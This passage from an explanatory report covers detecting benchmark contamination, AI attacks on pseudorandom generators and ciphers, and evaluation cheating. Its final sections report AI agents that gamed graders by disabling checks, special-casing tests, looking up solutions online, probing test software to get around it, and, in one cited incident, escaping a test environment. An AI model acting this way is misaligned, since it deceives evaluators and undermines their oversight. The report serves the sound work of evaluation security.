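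Sander and colleagues trained billion-parameter models from scratch and inserted the watermarked tests into the training data up to 16 times. The table shows how much each score rose and the p-value of the watermark test.

| Times inserted | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain, *p* = 0.5 | no gain, *p* = 0.5 | no gain, *p* = 0.13 |
| 4 | +4.3 points, *p* = 0.001 | +3.1 points, *p* = 0.06 | +5.1 points, *p* = 0.000002 |
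| 8 | +9.5 points, *p* = 0.000003 | +9.9 points, *p* = 0.00003 | +10.2 points, *p* < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2 points, *p* < 10⁻¹² | +24.9 points, *p* < 10⁻¹² | +23.5 points, *p* < 10⁻¹² |

These results are very good for gains of about ten points or more. The missed leak was on ARC-Challenge, the shortest of the three tests, which gives the auditor the fewest tokens to count. The experiment doesn't show how often such an audit would succeed over many training runs, but the p-values at eight insertions are far below the threshold for detection.

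The watermark has to be in place before release, and the auditor needs the model's token predictions, which for a closed model means asking the developer to run the check. The check also loses power if the model and the rewriting program use different tokenizers. Sander and colleagues designed the watermark for accidental leaks. A developer who wants to cheat can evade it by paraphrasing the questions again or training the model only to produce the answers. Rewriting can also damage questions, especially in mathematics, where there are few ways to say the same thing.

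### Comparing questions with paraphrases

Most existing benchmarks have neither a withheld half nor a watermark, so auditors often write new versions of the published questions and check whether the model does better on the originals.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) compared how five open models performed on published questions and on paraphrases of them. They used 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, and gave each question two paraphrases with the same facts and answer. Because a paraphrase may be harder than the original, they also wrote and paraphrased 100 new questions to estimate the ordinary effect of rewording. No model showed an advantage on the published wording that suggested prior exposure to it.

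That negative result is weak evidence. Opoku and Banahene simulated a ten-point advantage on the published wording, and their rule for declaring contamination detected it in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. A plain comparison of originals with paraphrases detected it at least 95% of the time, but that comparison can't distinguish exposure from a paraphrase that happens to be harder. The contamination rule detects less because it also accounts for the uncertainty in the small set of new questions. With 800 audited GSM8K questions and 200 new ones, its detection rate would rise to 58%.

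Paraphrases have a deeper problem. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 randomly chosen GSM8K questions, repeating the training four times for each model. They measured how much accuracy rose on these questions compared with 100 others they had withheld. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on unseen paraphrases | Gap visible to a paraphrase audit |
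|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

About 76% of the gain (with a wide margin of error, from 50% to 113%) carried over to the paraphrases, where the audit can't detect it. StableLM had learned nearly a fifth of the leaked questions, yet in the audit it would have scored slightly worse on the published wording.

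On ARC, the audit missed even more. The paraphrases reword the question but keep the four answer options, so a model that has memorized the correct option can select it in both versions. A leak raised StableLM's accuracy by 49 points on the originals and 51 on the paraphrases, so the visible gap was −2 points.

The same experiment shows why withheld questions are useful. Opoku and Banahene chose the leaked GSM8K questions at random, so comparing them with the other 100 amounts to comparing published and withheld items. This comparison shows the full 25-point gap, about four times the gap found by comparing with paraphrases. Some of the 25 points came from damage to the model rather than learning. In one run, OLMo's score fell 34 points on the questions it hadn't trained on and fell less on the leaked ones. Leaks in ordinary training are also likely to be far more diluted.

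### Looking inside the model

If exposure leaves a trace that doesn't show in the answers, an auditor with access to the weights might find it in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. Braun tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations at each layer. Braun let the probe read only the activations for the question, to keep it from detecting how well the model answers.

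The best test used models with 1.4 billion parameters that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. They had added a random part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, to the training data, with either 7 or 50 copies of each item. The rest of PIQA served as the withheld set. A classifier without access to the model scored about 51% at telling the two parts apart, close to chance, so it found little difference between them.

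The probe found no reliable sign of contamination at either level. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, but it was for 7 copies, while the tests for 50 copies found nothing. That result also depended on a correction for superficial differences between texts, and the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for noise in the correction.

Improved probes may work better, but a developer could defeat them by removing the trace from the model's internal numbers while leaving its behavior mostly unchanged. Braun recommends that benchmark makers withhold a random fraction of items at release. Auditors can also use this method on closed models, because they only need to compare scores on the published and withheld items.

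### An experiment that invites a leak

Researchers planted all the leaks above in small models. *PARAMETR-Bench* is an ongoing attempt to detect a natural leak in a commercial model. It generates data-analysis problems in physics, such as using the light from galaxies to estimate how fast an imaginary universe is expanding. A seed determines each problem's data and grading criteria, so the same generator produces both the published and withheld problems at the same difficulty.

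The project has published everything for seeds 10 to 13 on four tasks, including the input data and correct answers, in the hope that developers' web crawlers will collect the files. It keeps another four seeds per task private. If a later model trains on the published files, it should do better on the public seeds than on the private ones. The project fixed the public seeds and the hypothesis in advance, and ran both sets on four models in May 2026 as a baseline. It plans to revisit the question after about a year, and no results from later models have appeared yet.

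Four seeds per task can reveal only a very large leak. Each run involves about 1,900 yes-or-no grading criteria, and if these were independent, the comparison could detect a gap of about 4.5 points. But an early mistake in a problem usually causes many criteria to fail together, so the sample is closer to 16 problems on each side. If scores vary from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess, the smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection is

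2.8 × 15 × √(2/16) ≈ 15 points.

It is about 30 points for a single task with four problems on each side. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 35 seeds per task. Generating that many seeds costs almost nothing, but running agents on them costs significantly more. Using the baseline scores to adjust for unusually hard seeds would help a little.

A model that had memorized most of the published answers would probably still stand out. But that much memorization seems unlikely, because the model would have to recall particular numbers from a small set of files that may have appeared only once or twice among trillions of tokens. If the gap between scores on published and withheld items is near zero, the most likely explanations are that no developer used the files or that the experiment was too small, and neither would show that generated tests resist contamination.

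The private problems may not stay private. The generator's code is public, so anyone can reproduce them by guessing their seeds if those are small numbers like 10 to 13. The baseline runs also sent the private problems to models from four companies, and any company that kept them could train on them later. Scores would then rise on both the public and private sets, so comparing the two would not reveal the leak.

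### Leaks that raise both scores

Even with more items, comparing scores on the published and withheld halves can't detect that a model has learned the generator, as models did with CLadder. Such a model improves equally on both, so the gap stays at zero.

The same thing can happen without a generator, because the items in one benchmark resemble each other. *Soft contamination* defines a "semantic duplicate" as training text that has the same meaning as a test item in different words. It calls a model's generalization "shallow" if it extends only to such duplicates and to new examples from the same distribution. The withheld half consists of such new examples, so a model can do well on it with only shallow generalization.

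Opoku and Banahene saw this kind of spillover when they trained two very small models on half of a set of arithmetic questions. Both models then did slightly better on the published wording than on paraphrases, but this advantage differed little between the leaked questions and the rest. It was 1.8 points larger on the leaked questions in one model and 0.5 points smaller in the other, so the models had apparently learned the style of the whole set.

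Learning the generator also makes ordinary leaks harder to find, because memorization helps only on items the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model has memorized 20% of the published half. If it solves 60% of the items without memorization, it will score 8 points higher on the published half than on the withheld half, and an evaluator needs about 560 items in each half to detect the difference. If practice has brought the model to 90%, the same leak adds only 2 points, and detecting it takes about 3,200 items in each half.

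## Whether AI systems can break or bypass the hardness

Secret seeds, commitments and encrypted answer keys protect a test only as long as nobody can reverse the functions behind them. A function may have been easy to reverse from the start, or someone may find a faster method or use a bigger computer. A model may also get the answer without attacking the function.

### Random numbers that were never hard to predict

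A linear congruential generator is one of the simplest ways to produce numbers that look random. It multiplies the previous number by a constant *a*, adds a constant *c*, divides by *m* and keeps the remainder:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = (*a* × *x*ₜ + *c*) mod *m*.

With *a* = 5, *c* = 3, *m* = 16 and a first number of 1, it produces

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then repeats. The numbers seem to jump around, but odd and even numbers alternate. Dividing by 4 leaves remainders that repeat every four steps, and dividing by 8 leaves remainders that repeat every eight. In binary, anyone who looks back eight places already knows the last three of the next number's four digits.

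Small transformers can discover this method from examples. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict the next number, then tested them on sequences with values of *a* and *c* that were not in the training data. For *m* = 2,048, one layer was enough. The model's accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where looking back twice as far makes another binary digit predictable. Larger models succeeded with *m* as high as 2³², provided *m* was the same in training and testing. When *m* was also new, the models had to estimate it from the sequence first, and they succeeded only up to 2¹⁶.

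Permuted congruential generators disguise the pattern by shifting and mixing the digits and outputting only some of them. One is the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained models on several versions with a 16-bit internal state and 8-bit outputs. One model trained on all the versions predicted over 90% of outputs correctly after seeing 512 of them, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. Models trained on one version each were nearly perfect after 128 outputs.

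The number of outputs a model needs grows as ½√*m*, where *m* is the number of possible states. That is 128 outputs for a 16-bit state and 1,024 for a 22-bit state, the largest tested. NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit state, so if the trend continued, a model would need 2⁶³ outputs, or about 9 billion billion. All these models also trained only on generator output, up to 5 billion tokens. The experiments therefore don't show that a general-purpose model could predict a test's next question from the earlier ones.

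A developer may not need a transformer to predict a generator's output. If a test's public code contains *a*, *c* and *m*, a developer can calculate all the later outputs of a linear congruential generator from a single complete one. Python's default generator, the Mersenne Twister, takes more work, but 624 consecutive full outputs are enough to calculate the rest with the same kind of elimination that solves XOR-SAT. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, proved that a transformer with seventeen layers can simulate the Mersenne Twister. They also trained a model to near-perfect accuracy on the generator's output, but they measured accuracy on the training data, so the model may have memorized the numbers.

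Weak generators are especially risky for planted solutions, because the problem shows some of the random numbers and hides others. In the factory problems described earlier, an agent sees the table *A* but not the planted quantities *x*. If both come from the same weak stream, the agent may be able to work out the generator's state from *A* and then calculate *x*. A weak generator could also reveal the coin flips used to randomize answers.

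A cryptographic generator removes this weakness because no efficient program, including a transformer, can distinguish its output from coin flips. Any program that predicted the output better than chance could make that distinction. For example, a transformer that predicted the next bit correctly 51% of the time would be right about 20,400 times over 40,000 bits, which is four standard deviations more than the 20,000 expected for coin flips.

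### Hiding a secret behind small errors

Researchers have also trained transformers to attack *learning with errors*, a problem that many newer encryption schemes rely on. The secret is a list *s* of *n* whole numbers. The attacker sees many random lists *a*, each with a value

*b* = *a*₁*s*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*s*ₙ + *e* (mod *q*),

where *e* is a small random error. For example, take *q* = 17 and *s* = (1, 0, 1). For *a* = (5, 11, 9), the sum without an error is 14, and an error of −1 makes *b* equal to 13. Without the errors, the attacker could find *s* by elimination. With them, elimination fails, because each step combines the errors until they swamp the signal.

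Wenger and colleagues introduced the transformer attack in 2022, training a model to predict *b* from *a* and then using it to recover the secret. By 2024, follow-up attacks had recovered secrets with 1,024 entries, but only when nearly all the entries were zero. ML-KEM, the US encryption standard based on a structured version of the problem, uses secrets with 512 to 1,024 entries, most of which aren't zero. The attacks are therefore much further from breaking ML-KEM than the matching sizes suggest.

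General-purpose models may affect this field more. In late November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the family that includes learning with errors. Matishak and Martin report that the company found no practical consequences for current systems but said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". US guidance issued days later left the lattice-based standards unchanged. Test makers can mostly avoid this uncertainty, because seeds and commitments need only an ordinary cipher and a hash function.

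### What AI models can break

The broadest measurement of AI codebreaking comes from Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*. They collected 191 ciphers, hash functions, signature schemes and similar designs, most of them losing entries in competitions run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US encryption standards. The collection has two tiers:

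- Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks.
- Tier 2 contains 142 schemes for which, with four exceptions, they found no published practical attack. Models attack each one at full strength and in three weakened versions.

A separate challenge set contains weakened versions of well-studied ciphers such as AES, the most widely used encryption standard. Each has just enough steps removed that an attack is known but would take too long to run.

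The agent reads the scheme's source code and writes a program to attack it. A separate program holds the secrets, and the grader reruns the attack on new secrets. When a random guess would be right half the time in each round, the attack has to succeed in at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

| Schemes | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
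|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Tier 2, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

Each figure is the share of schemes that the model broke in at least one of two runs.

The models may have earned some of their Tier 1 scores by recalling the attacks, which are public. Fluri and colleagues checked this with AIMer, a signature scheme for which an efficient attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. Four of the six models used their own methods to recover AIMer's secret when they could collect enough data. None succeeded with the two smallest data allowances.

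Most of the full-strength breaks had little to do with hardness. Of the 14 schemes the models broke between them, ten broke because of coding errors in the reference software and two because the written specification left a gap. Only the other two had flaws in the design itself. One was SpoC, an encryption scheme from which Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each recovered the full 128-bit key with the same two queries. The other was KINDI, whose designers had published a proof that it resisted the type of attack Mythos 5 used. The attack exposed an error in that proof. Both flaws were apparently unknown before.

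These results suggest that a test maker should use a standard cipher from a well-tested library. No model broke full-strength AES or ChaCha. ChaCha, which many systems use to generate random numbers, scrambles its data in 20 rounds. The best attack that Fluri and colleagues list for their challenge set covers only 7 rounds and takes about 2¹⁴⁸ steps. In one attempt on a 4-round version, Mythos 5 ran a general-purpose solver that didn't finish in time.

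The models might do better with more time, because when they failed, they had usually already identified the right weakness. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, far more resources. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model developed two attacks, largely on its own, for roughly $100,000 each. One was on a reduced version of AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes the other, which halves the effective key size of HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST is considering as a standard. Neither attack affects systems in use.

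### Better algorithms and bigger computers

If P equaled NP, there would be no one-way functions. Whether P equals NP was still an open question at the start of December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture* (2026). Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that a research version of Claude found a proof of the VP versus VNP conjecture in November. The conjecture is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain formulas, and its proof doesn't settle P versus NP.

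Even an answer to P versus NP might not help a test maker much. A proof that P ≠ NP would still leave open whether one-way functions exist, and a proof that P = NP might come with an algorithm too slow to use on a 256-bit seed.

Attacks on keys of a fixed size can improve without any such breakthrough. Eisele reports that factoring the 896-bit RSA number took about 30 years of processor time over ten days, equivalent to roughly 1,100 processors working at once. This was mainly an engineering achievement, because it used existing factoring software that Claude had helped adapt.

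Google DeepMind's work on 1024-bit RSA found two new attacks. Kovacs reports that one reduces the computation needed to forge signatures and the other reduces the computation needed to factor keys. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that computation falls by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes four billion requests. That reduction is equivalent to shortening a secret key by less than two bits. It matters for 1024-bit RSA only because those keys were already close to the limit.

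The risk also depends on how long the answers must stay secret. Matishak and Martin report that the US National Security Agency has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Anyone could do the same with an encrypted answer key. Breaking the encryption later wouldn't hurt a test whose answers are published after a week, but it would ruin one meant to stay in use for ten years. Commitments are safer in this respect, because a commitment only has to hide its contents until the tester opens it.

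### Why tests have less margin than ciphers

A cipher's designers can add a huge safety margin because honest users have the key and never have to solve the hard problem. Test-takers have no key, so a test problem has to be small enough for a good model to solve. A better algorithm can therefore make a test too easy while leaving a cipher secure. Suppose someone finds a method that takes the square root of the previous number of steps. A cipher that took 2²⁵⁶ steps to break would still take 2¹²⁸, which is far out of reach. A test problem that took 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, would now take about 33,000.

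Choosing the right problem size is also difficult. Fluri and colleagues report that the best known attacks on reduced versions of AES take about 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. At a billion steps a second, these attacks would take less than a ten-thousandth of a second, about 18 minutes and about 40 trillion years, respectively. No number of rounds would suit a test maker who wanted a problem that took a day.

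Shrinking a problem can also introduce accidental defects. For most schemes, Fluri and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 propose the weakened versions, and some of them were defective. For example, one hash function ignored the last part of the message. Each model got eight or nine of its Tier 2 wins from defects like these.

Matrix multiplication shows that the best known method for a problem can change even after decades of research. The standard school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. Researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) describes how OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 2.25 in October 2026, then a proof in November that no method can do better. For *n* = 10,000, lowering the exponent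 from 2.37 to 2.25 would cut the work to about a third, ignoring constant factors. The earlier record methods had such large constant factors that nobody used them in practice.

The November proof offers the kind of guarantee test makers would like, because it rules out a faster method while keeping the problem feasible. But it covers only one problem, which a computer can solve easily. The gap between solving and checking is also small. A standard randomized check of a matrix product takes about *n*² steps, so for *n* = 10,000 the fastest possible method takes only about ten times as long as the check, again ignoring constant factors.

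### Getting the answer without solving the problem

A hardness proof assumes that the solver receives a problem and returns an answer. In a real evaluation, an agent may also have files, a network connection and some influence over the software that grades it. Its chance of passing is at most

Pr[solves the problem] + Pr[finds the answer elsewhere] + Pr[misleads the grader].

The proof limits only the chance of solving the problem, so the total can be high even when the mathematics is perfect.

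The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has measured how often agents pass in these other ways. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman described a search of CAISI's past evaluations for cheating. They define cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, regardless of what the model understood or intended. They distinguish *solution contamination*, which is acquired contamination, from *grader gaming*, in which an agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

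| Test | What the agents did | Type | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of security puzzles | Found published solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that worked only for the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
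| CVE-Bench, a set of known security flaws | Caused the required effect without using the specified flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These rates are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. They are also averages over several models. All five cases of code written to satisfy the tests came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated in this way on 1% of its 498 tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different now.

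The answer to each Cybench puzzle is a secret string. CAISI found that all 14 models tried to guess a string at least once, some of them on most of their attempts, and none ever succeeded. Guessing failed because there were too many possible strings, but that hardness didn't stop four runs from finding the string on the internet.

Making a problem harder can even encourage cheating, because a model that can't solve it honestly can pass only by cheating. CAISI cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made tasks impossible to pass without cheating. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more. Fluri and colleagues saw similar behavior in *CryptanalysisBench*. On full-strength schemes, models usually concluded that the cipher was secure, and most then spent the rest of their time looking for a way around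 the test software. GPT-5.5 did this most aggressively. Opus 4.8 tried a real attack, then reported that it had failed.

### What isolation and transcript review add

Isolation makes the real test more like the one in the proof. In *CryptanalysisBench*, the agent works in one container, and a second container holds all the secrets and responds only to queries the rules allow. To get a secret, the agent has to break either the cipher or the separation between the containers. A test maker can protect a seed and answer key the same way.

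CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the center now runs coding tests offline. In cybersecurity tests, agents can still install software and visit approved sites, because human experts need those resources too. When the testing company Scale AI blocked a single site, which hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%. The web-search results for *BeyondBench* suggested that network access is less of a risk for problems generated from a secret seed.

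Protecting the grader requires separate measures. SWE-bench Verified restores its test files before grading, so agents that edited them gained nothing. CAISI also suggests extra checks that the agent can't see. A generator can produce any number of these checks from a new secret seed. An agent's program that contains only the answers to the visible cases will fail on the new ones. Hidden checks don't help if the agent can change the software that runs them.

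Transcript review can catch cheating that these measures miss. CAISI uses several AI models to rate each transcript from 1 to 10 for confidence that it shows a particular kind of cheating. The reported detections had an average rating of at least 5, and people then confirmed the successful cases. The reviewers were more reliable when they had the intended solution for comparison. For expert-written tests, sharing solutions with reviewers creates another way they could leak, so CAISI suggests releasing the solutions only on request.

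A review that finds no cheating only puts an upper limit on the true rate of cheating. If a perfect reviewer finds none in 500 runs, that limit is about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If the reviewer misses one case in five, the limit rises to about 0.75%.

Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. They argue that a transcript cannot show that the isolation held, because an escaped agent may no longer leave a reliable record. They therefore recommend monitoring the boundary separately and recording the result alongside the score.
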